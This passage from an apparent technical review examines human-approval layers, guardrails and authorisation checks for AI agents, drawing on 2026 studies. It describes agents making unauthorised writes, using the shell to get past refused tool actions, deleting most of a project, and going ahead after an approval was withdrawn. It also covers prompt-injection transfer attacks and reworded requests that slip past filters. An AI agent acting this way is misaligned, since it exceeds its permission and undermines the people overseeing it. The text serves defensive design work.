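Sankar and colleagues prove that the decision code matches a separate formal definition of these rules for every possible history of calls. When they replayed the records of their customer service tests, all 7,720 decisions were the same. The proof does not cover the program that reads the database and supplies the facts. If that program reports the wrong owner for an order, the layer will apply the rules correctly but to the wrong customer.

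Even when every condition holds, the layer guarantees only that a person consented to the action, not that the consent was wise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proves a similar theorem: if the gate is correct and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can make a forbidden action run. The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee". The model can still propose harmful actions, and in an approval layer the reviewer can still accept them. For example, if a reviewer approves the deletion of 412 accounts, the layer works as designed when it lets the deletion run, even if 30 of those accounts belong to customers with unpaid invoices.

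### A banking agent with the same rule in two places

The condition about paths matters in practice. An experiment with a simulated bank shows what happens when a check is near an action but not directly on the path to it. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 97 customer service tasks, such as opening accounts and handling disputes, with a language model playing the customer. In every task, the agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything. The researchers counted a write as unauthorised if it came before a successful call to the tool that logs the verification.

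The study compared three versions of an agent, all running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The baseline had the tools and the bank's instructions, with no added control code. The second version was a phase machine, in which code moved the conversation through a fixed series of phases: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Each phase allowed only certain tools. Before each move into the execution phase, the code checked whether the agent had verified the customer and, if not, sent the conversation back to verification. The third version was the baseline plus a single check at the write tools. If the agent called one of these tools before verifying the customer, the code intercepted the call and returned a request to verify the customer first.

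| Version | Tasks scored | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93 | 4.3% | 46.2% | 0.9 cents |
| Phase machine | 90 | 4.4% | 20.0% | 1.6 cents |
| Check at the write tools | 96 | 0% | 49.0% | 2.2 cents |

When the check was placed at the tools, none of the agent's 467 write calls ran before verification. The phase machine had the same rule in equally deterministic code but did no better than having no code.

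The check for the execution phase depended on the program's estimate of where the conversation had got to, which could be wrong. If the program classified the agent as giving general advice or confirming a finished job, that check didn't run, and a write issued at that moment went through. The check at the write tools didn't use this estimate. It tested whether the call would change something and whether a verification was on record.

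Placement also helps explain the difference in completed tasks. An agent blocked by the tool check could verify the customer and try again, with all its tools still available. The phase machine withheld tools based on its estimate of the phase and triggered repeated retries, which probably both reduced the number of tasks it completed. But the tool check made the work more expensive, because some conversations grew longer.

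The baseline and the phase machine each had an unauthorised write in only four tasks, so the difference from the tool check's zero could be chance. The design of the code is stronger evidence, because it makes an unauthorised write impossible unless the write bypasses the check, and none did in 467 attempts. Lim and colleagues tried the tool check on only one model, which already followed the rule most of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a harder test, because without added code it made an unauthorised write in 41.7% of tasks. The phase machine cut that to 11.7%, but correctly completed tasks fell from 25.0% to 5.3%.

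The experiment involved no human judgement. The customer was simulated, and a program can check whether a verification is on record. An approval layer would check for a recorded approval at the same point, and the experiment supports putting the check there. It did not test whether a person would have given the right answer. The agent also logged the verification itself, so the zero shows that verification came first, not that it was thorough.

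*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates two checks in IBM's agent CUGA. A filter examines the user's request at the start, and an approval step examines the tools that the agent's code is about to use, just before the code runs. The filter blocks "delete every contact in CRM" (a CRM is a customer database). When a reworded request gets past the filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, the approval step pauses it. The researchers staged this scenario, so it can't show how often the approval step would work, but it illustrates why the later check is stronger. However a user words a request, the agent has to call a tool to carry it out.

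### The case for fixed rules, and the objection

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells controls of this kind, makes the general argument for them in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He points out that people use agents because agents find their own way around obstacles. A safeguard that steers the model's reasoning has to restrict that flexibility, and it is hard to guarantee what a flexible problem-solver will think of. Brooker considers careful prompting and training valuable for getting the work done but insufficient for safety. He would put the agent in a "box", a layer of exact, deterministic rules outside it. The agent can reach its tools only through a gateway that applies the rules, and the network blocks every other exit. This is one way to make sure that all paths pass through the layer.

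His example is an agent that issues refunds. Suppose the gateway enforces two rules: a refund can't exceed the original price, and each order gets at most one. Total refunds then can't exceed what customers paid, so the company can work out its greatest possible loss without knowing anything about the model or the latest attack. The rules limit the damage but don't improve the agent's decisions, so an attacker might still obtain undeserved refunds. The gateway also decides every call by rule, whereas an approval layer adds a person for the calls that a rule can't settle.

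Uchibeke's contest offers some evidence that a policy enforced in code can block a transfer even when an attacker has persuaded the model to make it. At the hardest level, contestants sometimes convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and it attempted the transfer. The policy engine blocked it every time, and none of 879 attempts succeeded. However, this result is limited evidence because the policy at that level set a transfer limit of zero dollars, which would have blocked legitimate transfers too.

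The easiest level used the same engine with a permissive policy, and 74.6% of attempts succeeded. The model declined to make the transfer in about a quarter of attempts. The engine enforced its policy as deterministically as before, but the policy permitted the theft, so the engine allowed 581 of the 586 calls that reached it.

The main objection to fixed rules is that somebody has to write them exactly, and the code enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. For example, the sample policy in Brooker's article lets the refund agent issue any refund under 500. It has no condition about the original price or earlier refunds, so on its own it would permit ten refunds of 499 for the same order. Brooker offers it only to show what a policy looks like, but a company that copied it, believing it contained the two rules from his example, would get no error message.

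Michael and Roesner's survey shows how hard it is to combine exact rules with little effort for the user. Of the 21 systems, 12 enforce their rules deterministically, three of them by asking the user. The researchers warn that deterministic systems "demand exacting policy specifications". Twelve systems, including five of the deterministic ones, try to spare users from writing rules, for example by accepting plain language or by having a model predict what the user would permit. Two of these twelve have formally defined rules, but neither enforces them deterministically. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, so a mistaken rule may be hard to correct.

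The five commercial agents in the survey generally did better on changing permissions, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept a folder permission in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. When enforcing permissions, the agents tended either to prompt users constantly or to act without asking, mostly relying on a model reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, asked about every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve any of them in advance. Michael and Roesner criticise the agents for forcing users to choose between constant prompts and a loss of control. Well-written fixed rules that settle clear cases without a prompt would ease this choice.

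LeanGuard gives an idea of how much work that takes. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean, to cover a simulated shop, airline and phone company. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid when they ran without the layer, and none when they ran with it. But two of the rules were stricter than the businesses' actual policies, and 164 of the calls the layer stopped broke only those two. The proofs could not reveal this because they show only that the code follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

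A blunter policy blocked far more useful work. In a second set of tests, which covered attacks on agents in seven fields, the layer let agents read the customer's own records and public data but change nothing. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tests, the layer even stopped agents from registering patients. The phone company's agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before, because those tasks rarely required changing data.

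Part of that loss occurred because the test had no human reviewer. The layer could accept a fresh confirmation for a sensitive write, but the researchers supplied none, and most of the legitimate calls it stopped needed one. A reviewer could have approved many of them. With an "ask" rule, unlike a plain "deny" rule, the company doesn't have to describe every acceptable deletion in advance, because someone who knows the customers can decide the doubtful cases.

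## Which actions the layer stops, and which it misses

A person can decide a doubtful case only if the approval layer detects it and holds the action for review. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the layer holds. If an agent proposes ten harmful actions in a year and the layer holds eight, coverage is 80%. The other two run without the reviewer seeing them, so even a careful reviewer can't stop them.

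The layer needs some form of risk classification to sort calls into those that can run, those that need a person's approval and those it should refuse. Requiring approval for every call would cover more actions, but *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that this produces "rubber-stamp approvals".

### Four kinds of rule and one email

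Suppose the agent that tidies the customer database also has a `send_email` tool. It proposes to send a spreadsheet of customers with unpaid invoices to Dana in the company's accounts department. Later it proposes the same email, with the same attachment, to someone at a supplier. The email to Dana is routine, while the one to the supplier would reveal customers' debts to an outsider. The layer could use any of these rules:

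| What the rule checks | Example | Email to Dana | Same email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Ask before `send_email` | Asks | Asks |
| Arguments | Ask if the address is outside the company's domain | Runs | Asks |
| Resource touched | Ask if the attachment contains customer records | Asks | Asks |
| Predicted consequence | Ask if customer data would leave the company | Runs | Asks |

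A rule based on the tool name is easy to write, but it treats the two emails the same. If the prompts about Dana become a nuisance, the company can't turn them off without also turning off the prompts for the other email.

A rule that checks the action's arguments separates the emails by address, which works in this case. It would fail if the agent wrote to an internal mailing list that also forwards to an outside accountant, because the address looks internal and the email would go out without approval.

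To apply a rule on resources, the layer must identify which files, records or accounts a call would touch. Such a rule stops the email to the mailing list because the attached spreadsheet contains customer records. It also stops the harmless email to Dana, because it applies regardless of who receives the attachment. The rule works only if the layer can identify what is in the spreadsheet.

A rule on consequences comes closest to what the company cares about. It can also cover a chat message or a shared document, since customer data can leave the company through those. But a person or program has to predict the consequence before the call runs.

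An action's risk also depends on what the agent did earlier. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out. A harness that tracks the session could therefore let the agent email outsiders freely until it opens the customer table, then require approval for each email to an outsider.

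AWS also recommends deciding whether an action needs approval by looking at both its fixed properties and the circumstances of the request, such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. Two hundred emails in a minute may need approval even if each one alone would not.

### Why names and command text are not enough

Coding agents rely heavily on rules about tool names and command text. Many commands can have the same effect, so a rule that names some ways of deleting a file misses the others. The same command can also have different effects in different settings, but a rule that matches text has to treat every case alike. For example, the effect of `psql -f cleanup.sql` depends on what the file contains.

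These gaps show up often in the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 147 of them, one of the harness's guardrails failed. The guardrails were rules on the harness's built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach. Zhong and colleagues divide the failures into three kinds, and one report can belong to more than one:

- **Shell loophole (77 reports).** The harness refused an action through a built-in tool, or had a rule against it, but the agent could do the same thing through the shell, where the rule did not apply.
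- **Effect-blind filter (52 reports).** The harness did check shell commands, but it compared their text with a list of patterns. Harmful commands that matched no pattern got through, and so did approved commands that had an unexpected effect.
- **Sandbox misfit (41 reports).** The sandbox blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or left the agent free to damage files inside it. When a command fails in a sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

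An agent can use the loophole without intending to evade anything. If it treats a refusal as an obstacle, as agents do in many cases of overreach, it may try the next tool that could finish the job.

In 130 reports, many of them also among the 147, a rigid policy did not fit the task. Some policies were too permissive and let agents overwrite credential files or discard work not saved to version control. Others were so strict that people removed them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Guardrail failures and rigid policies together account for the 218 reports in which the harness contributed.

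None of these numbers is an estimate of coverage, because people rarely report the harmful actions that a guardrail stopped.

Coverage also depends on which product someone uses. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six coding agents. The two middle columns below apply only to the built-in file tools:

| Product | Changing a file in the project | Using files outside the project | Default rules for shell commands |
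|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 |

Three of the six let the agent overwrite any file in the project without a prompt. (The Claude Code row covers only its fixed rules, not its model reviewer.) The last column is a poor guide to safety. Copilot's 122 rules take up 5,600 lines of code, but they classify a command by its text, not by what it does.

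Zhong and colleagues propose enforcing the rule at the resource. If the file system enforces a rule on a folder, the rule applies to every command that tries to use the folder, so nobody has to list the commands. This stops an agent from using the shell to get around rules on files. Emails and payments would need similar rules at the mail server or the bank.

### A language model that sorts tools by consequence

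Rules based on consequences would avoid much of this trouble if something could reliably predict the consequences. An agent may have access to hundreds of tools from many suppliers, and few users could write a rule for each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a language model could sort tools into categories by their consequences. The user writes one rule for a category, such as "never delete anything", and code applies it to every tool the model put in that category.

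When Yan's program discovers a new tool, it gives Claude Sonnet 5 the tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. The model returns three kinds of label:

1. what the tool does, such as read, modify, delete, send or spend (a tool can have several of these labels)
2. whether it handles sensitive data, such as health or financial records
3. whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world

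The program stores the labels and looks them up each time the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the program applies the strictest one. If the model returns an invalid answer, or its confidence is below 0.6, the program asks the user.

To get a standard of comparison, Yan selected 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three people labelled them independently. Their agreement was 0.88 for what the tools do and 0.89 for the other two kinds of label, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So people can apply the categories consistently, and vague definitions are probably not the main reason for the model's errors. But they worked from the same descriptions as the model and never ran the tools, so if a description was wrong, they could all agree on a wrong label.

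Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and kept 100 for the test. The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of those 100, but got the complete set of action labels right for only 69%. For example, if a tool closes a customer's account and emails the customer a notice, the model might label it "modify" and leave out "send". The main action is right, but a rule against sending messages won't stop the email. The model matched people's labels for data sensitivity on 78% of the tools, and for effects on others on 87%.

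The labels also varied between runs. Yan picked ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and had the model label each ten times. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels on different runs.

In one simulation, the user set a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced misses from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. This didn't help more because the model's confidence was high for most of its mistakes, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

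The 14% is a share of tools, not of harmful calls. Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, so a typical set might produce fewer misses. However, Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not ones written to mislead the model, which a malicious supplier could easily provide. Yan concludes that the sorting is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own".

The program would also fail to distinguish the email to Dana from the one to the supplier, because it labels each tool once and ignores the arguments of each call, such as the recipient in `send_email`. With one set of labels per tool, a rule on consequences works much like a rule on tool names, except that the user doesn't have to know the names.

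### Fixed rules that rest on a model's labels

In a system like Yan's, deterministic code relies on labels that can vary because a model assigns them. If the model has labelled a deleting tool as "modify", a "never delete" rule will not stop it. Storing the labels keeps them from changing between calls, but it also preserves mistakes until someone corrects them. Because tools that are hard to label get different labels on different runs, two offices could install the same tool, write the same rules and end up with different protection.

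AWS advises against giving a model this much authority, because a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could fall for the same trick and mark a dangerous request as low-risk. It recommends deterministic logic as the "authoritative signal", with a model's classification as an optional input that fixed code checks again. Yan's model is less exposed to such tricks because it reads tool descriptions rather than emails or web pages, though those descriptions still come from the tools' suppliers.

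The better argument for fixed rules is that an attacker can't override them with persuasive text, and that people can read and correct them. Simple rules didn't classify the tools more accurately than the model. When Yan sorted all 120 tools by keywords in their names and descriptions, this gave the complete set of action labels for 43%, compared with 72.5% for the model. The model's figure includes the 20 tools used to refine its instructions.

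A company can get some of the advantages of both fixed rules and a model's judgment. A person could check the labels for the tools the company uses most, perhaps starting from a model's draft, and the code could require approval for any tool that nobody has checked. The model could then add approval prompts but never remove one that a fixed rule requires, so its mistakes would waste the reviewer's time without reducing the fixed rules' coverage. This works well for a company with forty tools, but less well for an agent that keeps finding new ones.

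### What published guidance says to gate

AWS suggests a baseline with three levels. Read-only operations run freely, and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Higher-risk operations, including financial transactions, deletions and external communications, need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. In the running example, the agent could read the whole customer table without approval, but the email to the supplier would need the strictest approval. This division seems reasonable, provided the layer recognises every way data can leave.

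The baseline, applied literally, also requires approval for every corrected postcode, so AWS accepts "don't ask again" permissions for routine work. It would limit each permission to a specific command, form of argument or resource. For higher-risk operations, it would either rule out such permissions or have someone reconfirm them regularly. These limits would allow a permission to email Dana's address but not one to send any email, which would remove human review from a whole class of actions.

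OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers unintended actions by AI agents under "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The risk was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models and is third on the 2026 list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says in the announcement (OWASP, 2026) that the 2026 list is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data.

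OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends human approval for "high-impact actions", and its example is an application that posts on social media for a user. It leaves developers to decide which actions count as high-impact, but it places the approval step for a post in the code that does the posting or in the system behind it. OWASP also wants those systems to check every request themselves instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed. For the email, this could mean a mail server that holds any message sending customer records to an outside address, whether the agent wrote it with `send_email` or through the shell. This advice addresses the loophole behind 77 of the reports more directly than a longer list of commands would.

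A layer can also use the Model Context Protocol's tool labels in its rules. The current version of the standard dates from July 2026. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the client program (the harness) to treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that the client ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it.

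The maintainers reported in March 2026 that many servers supplied no labels, and that clients differed in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults for unlabelled tools. Most clients also assumed that users trust any server they install. Someone who installs a calendar tool is therefore treated as trusting its labels too, probably without knowing that it has any. The maintainers recommend using labels as one input to a policy and relying on deterministic controls for guarantees, which is close to AWS's position.

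A working group on the Model Context Protocol is considering whether to let labels change at runtime. For now, a client has to check the address itself if it is to ask for approval for the supplier but not for Dana.

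## What an approved command can set off

An approval layer can pause a command that needs review and display it accurately without showing the reviewer what it will do. For example, the approval prompt for `psql -f cleanup.sql` shows the file's name but not the SQL in it.

The effects of many everyday commands depend on files in the project. For example, programmers use `make clean && make` to delete the files left over from an earlier build of a program and then build it again. A project file called the Makefile lists what the cleaning step deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command in response to the same request. In one, the cleaning step removes only the `build/` folder, which the next step recreates. In the other, it removes the source code and the repository's history.

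Business tools can have hidden effects too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The change sets off a trigger (an instruction that the database runs automatically when certain data changes), which adds a notification that nobody approved. The tool reports success, and anyone who looks up the invoice finds it correctly marked. In the customer database, a similar trigger could email every customer whose account the agent marks as inactive, and nobody could recall those emails even after changing the accounts back.

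Some calls are harmful only because of earlier steps in the same task. In these examples, a single call is enough.

### Two approvals and what followed

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares approvals with what the approved commands went on to do. The paper defines "approval laundering" as a case where the approval record names the command exactly but omits an effect of the work the command starts. Ordinary software produces this gap without any dishonesty, despite what the term suggests, and the same chain of events follows when a person types the command.

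One of their cases involves Vite, a widely used tool for building websites. Claude Code, working on a copy of Vite's code, asked to run `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile`. The package manager pnpm downloads and installs the outside code that a project depends on. The prompt contained the exact command, and the log of the session contains an approval. Following its normal rules, pnpm then ran the project's `postinstall` script, a command that a project can set to run after an installation. The script started simple-git-hooks, a program that sets up further scripts for Git to run later. The run also wrote the file `node_modules/.modules.yaml`.

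The researchers sort effects into six classes: starting a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container (a package of software that runs in isolation), and calling a tool through the Model Context Protocol. The Vite approval covered starting a process, but the run also changed files. Someone who knows package managers would have expected the file changes, but they would also have expected network access, which the researchers did not find in this run.

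In the other case, general knowledge would not have helped a reviewer. Two coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, each called a tool for looking up documentation, which sent the request to a remote server. The approval records named the tool correctly, but a tool call doesn't show where the tool runs, and tools of this kind can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. A reviewer could have learned that the agent's query was about to leave the computer by opening `.mcp.json`, a 123-byte configuration file in the project folder.

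Neither run caused any reported harm. But a reviewer who approves an install command without knowing about the `postinstall` script would also approve it if the script did something unwanted.

### Identical records that need different answers

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also built two copies of a small project to show when such a gap matters. In both, the agent's command is `npm run build`, which tells the package manager npm to run the project's own build script. The copies differ only in the file `build.js`, which writes a file in both but in the second copy then contacts a network address. That address was on the same computer, so the test sent nothing out. The researchers' policy permits processes and file changes but forbids network access. An approver should therefore allow the command in the first copy and refuse it in the second, but can't tell which copy is which from the command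 alone.

The general argument is short. Let *I* be everything the approver can take into account, *F* the rule that turns it into a decision, and *q* the correct decision. Suppose that for two executions

*I*₁ = *I*₂, but *q*₁ ≠ *q*₂.

Then *F*(*I*₁) = *F*(*I*₂), because the same rule receives the same input. The correct answers differ, so the rule is wrong about at least one script. Deciding at random doesn't help. If the rule allows the command with probability *p*, it is right about the harmless script with probability *p* and about the other with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

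A more capable approver has the same limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the approver on 38 pairs of business tasks. One version in each pair was clean and the other had a hidden extra effect, but the information available beforehand was identical. The model allowed 8 pairs, refused 6 and escalated 24. Since each decision applied to both versions, it let 8 clean tasks run and stopped 30 hidden effects. Each additional pair allowed would have let one more clean task and one more hidden effect run.

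The limit applies only if the approver's complete input is the same in both cases. If the approver also receives the text of `build.js`, a good rule can separate them. A human reviewer who wrote the Makefile, or who opens it before answering, has information that the record lacks. The limit also doesn't apply when both executions should get the same decision. For example, a company that lets every build use the network doesn't need to distinguish the two scripts.

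Zhang, Xia and colleagues list four options for when nobody can obtain the missing information in time: assume the command will have every effect it might have, ask again when the command reaches the uncertain step, refuse it, or run it somewhere that contains any damage.

### What an approver could learn beforehand

The missing information often exists before the command runs. To measure how much, Zhang, Xia and colleagues paired 111 approval records with traces of what the commands did. They counted the records that omitted at least one class of effect, then recounted after adding general knowledge of what each command does, and again after also adding the project's own files, such as `.mcp.json`.

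| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Gaps in the record alone | With knowledge of the command | With project files too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed test cases | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared test cases run in several coding agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real public projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

General knowledge filled 23 of the 40 gaps, and the project files filled four more. For the real projects, the files covered everything the records left out, although the researchers did this analysis after the runs.

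The 40 gaps are weak evidence of how often approvals go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers picked commands that start other work, and many of the effects were as harmless as Vite's new file. The six classes are also coarse, since "changes files" covers both writing to a build folder and overwriting the customer list. The researchers had evidence that someone had permitted the command for only 8 of the 40 gaps, and they couldn't document the full chain from approved content to observed effect for any of them. The study is therefore better evidence of what approval records omit than of real actions that exceeded an approval.

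A reviewer needs the information before answering, so the researchers also wrote a program that reads a project's files and predicts a command's effects. They fixed the program and its predictions in advance, then ran 18 workflows from 18 projects that they had not used to develop it. Half were low-risk controls. One workflow failed during setup, which left 17 to score:

| | Command only | With project files |
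|---|---|---|
| Actual effects that the program predicted | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| Predicted effects that occurred | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Workflows with every effect right and none extra | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects missing from the approval record | 10 | 3 |

(The percentages are averages across workflows.) The three effects still missing were all file changes.

This accuracy required many more prompts. The researchers' policy triggered an extra approval prompt in 17 of the 18 workflows, because it did so whenever the files showed that a command would start other work. In 9 of the 17 workflows that ran, the extra prompt appeared even though the command had no class of effect that the command-only record hadn't already disclosed. When almost every command triggers an extra prompt, reviewers learn little from the prompts about which commands deserve a closer look.

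The researchers later tried asking for extra approval only when the prediction added an effect or contained a warning. That reduced the extra approvals to 7 of 18, but it skipped 2 of the 7 workflows in which the command-only record was incomplete. They tried this rule on results they already had, so it could do worse on new projects.

Reading a script also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of what it will do. When the researchers rewrote the networking version of `build.js` in five other ways, their check wrongly allowed two of the rewrites.

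Observing what a command does avoids some of this guesswork. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in a container without network access and reports the effects to a language model, which decides whether to keep or discard the result. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a project's tool deletes or overwrites a protected file, each paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues also found that giving the approver either predicted or observed effects reduced harm, but only observed effects reduced needless blocking.

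EffectMatch, the system from *Beyond Approved Actions*, does something similar for databases. It makes the update provisionally, compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones, and cancels the update if they differ. Observing the effects distinguished all 38 pairs that had looked identical beforehand. Both systems use staging, which means holding changes apart until someone or something commits them. They can't preview the effects of sending an email this way, because a sent email can't be held back.

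### Tying an approval to one action

Better information about a command helps only if the command that runs is the one the reviewer examined. If the agent edits `build.js` after the reviewer has read it, the approved command runs code the reviewer never saw. Binding prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact action reviewed.

European payment law already requires a form of binding. When a bank applies the strict form of customer authentication to an online payment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires it to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's approval produces a code specific to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the bank may accept it only once. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and to the named payees. Banks may skip the procedure for some payments, including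 many small ones.

The rule can be this simple because an amount and a payee describe most of what matters about a payment. A shell command has no equally short description, so its approval has to fix more. For `psql -f cleanup.sql`, it would need these parts:

| What the approval needs | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The exact command and arguments | The agent gets a yes for the test database and runs the command on the live one |
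| The contents of the files that the command runs | The agent revises `cleanup.sql` after the reviewer has read it |
| An expiry time | The agent uses Monday's approval on Friday, after customers have placed new orders |
| A single use | The agent sees an error and runs the whole cleanup again |
| A recheck just before execution | A manager withdraws the approval and the command runs anyway |

To detect changes to a file, the layer can store a hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The layer calculates the hash again before execution and refuses the call if it has changed. But one hash may not be enough, because `cleanup.sql` can load another file, and an install script can download code that changes from day to day. Zhang, Xia and colleagues would therefore also fix which program runs the command and what state the project starts in.

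In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules, a permit matches one operation with exact arguments, and the system uses it up even if the tool fails. The reviewer then has to approve the call again before a retry, even if the first attempt did nothing. Without this rule, an automatic retry could send the same email twice.

*HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, separates approving an action from sending it. Once the system allows an action, it creates a right to send that specific request at most once. Just before sending, it checks again that the approval and the authority behind it are still valid, then permanently uses up the right. The second check leaves less time for an approval to become outdated unnoticed.

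Some agent products have failed to bind approvals correctly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security notices about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 cases, the product executed something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter.

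Relying on the agent to notice such changes isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with instructions that stated the authorisation rule, then changed an approval or a related fact partway through. When they were notified in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

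Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the final check in the service that carries out the action, and makes the check and the action a single step so that nothing can change between them. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish software after someone had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the state of the software published it in all twelve cases, whereas one that also checked the approval published it in none. A refusal at the last moment doesn't have to end the task. In one set of twelve refusals, the agents had received no notice of the withdrawal, and in eleven of them they published to a separately authorised test environment instead, as their instructions allowed.

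The service also has to check each approval as a whole. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, approves it again after the ticket moves to version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. Badly written code might check separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval refers to version 8. Both checks would pass, even though the only active approval is for version 7.

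### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these requirements in one design. In its example, a coding agent proposes a change to a program, and a reviewer examines the change, the test results and the project's rules before approving the merge into the main version. When people did this work themselves, the person who approved the merge usually held the login used for it. With an agent, the reviewer may approve the merge in one program while the agent holds the login in another, so the agent could merge without approval.

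In the design, only a small program called the commit adapter holds that login. The system writes the reviewer's decision, with a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, to a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The adapter carries out the merge only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took form a valid path through its plan, and that path includes the required kind of approval.
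2. The decision relies on the version of the policy and the state of the ledger that the system fixed at the start.
3. The change about to go in has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited the change, the edited version has to match.
4. If the decision comes from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it passes separate tests and has its own new entry in the ledger.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge. It can use each decision only once per transaction.

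The evaluation tested parts of the design, but not a working deployment. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 artificial plans, including some with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of approval, or approval on only some of the branches. The plan checker made no mistakes. This is a useful test of the code for the first condition, but the researchers chose the faults themselves. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 decisions in three public datasets. In the 252,386 cases where the data included the approved text or code, the rebuilt copy had the right hash.

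The same data gave them a way to examine the reuse of approvals. They simulated a system that repeats an earlier decision whenever the recorded context matches exactly, and compared the results with what people had actually decided:

| Dataset | Decisions | Reviews skipped | Decisions that differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
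| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The last column is a share of all decisions. When the system skipped review of a writing suggestion, its decision differed from the writer's about 38% of the time. People often want different things in situations that look identical in the records, so "don't ask again" calls for caution. But a different decision isn't necessarily a mistake, and a writer's preferences about sentences are weak evidence of how someone would decide about deleting customers. The datasets also lacked proof of the reviewers' authority, so the simulation couldn't apply all the tests the design requires for reuse.

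An automatic rule that skipped review for short translated passages did worse. It applied to passages that passed a few mechanical checks, and it raised the share of skipped reviews from 16.8% to 25.0%. In roughly 63% of the additional cases, the person had decided differently. The researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule because the ledger listed the basis for each decision.

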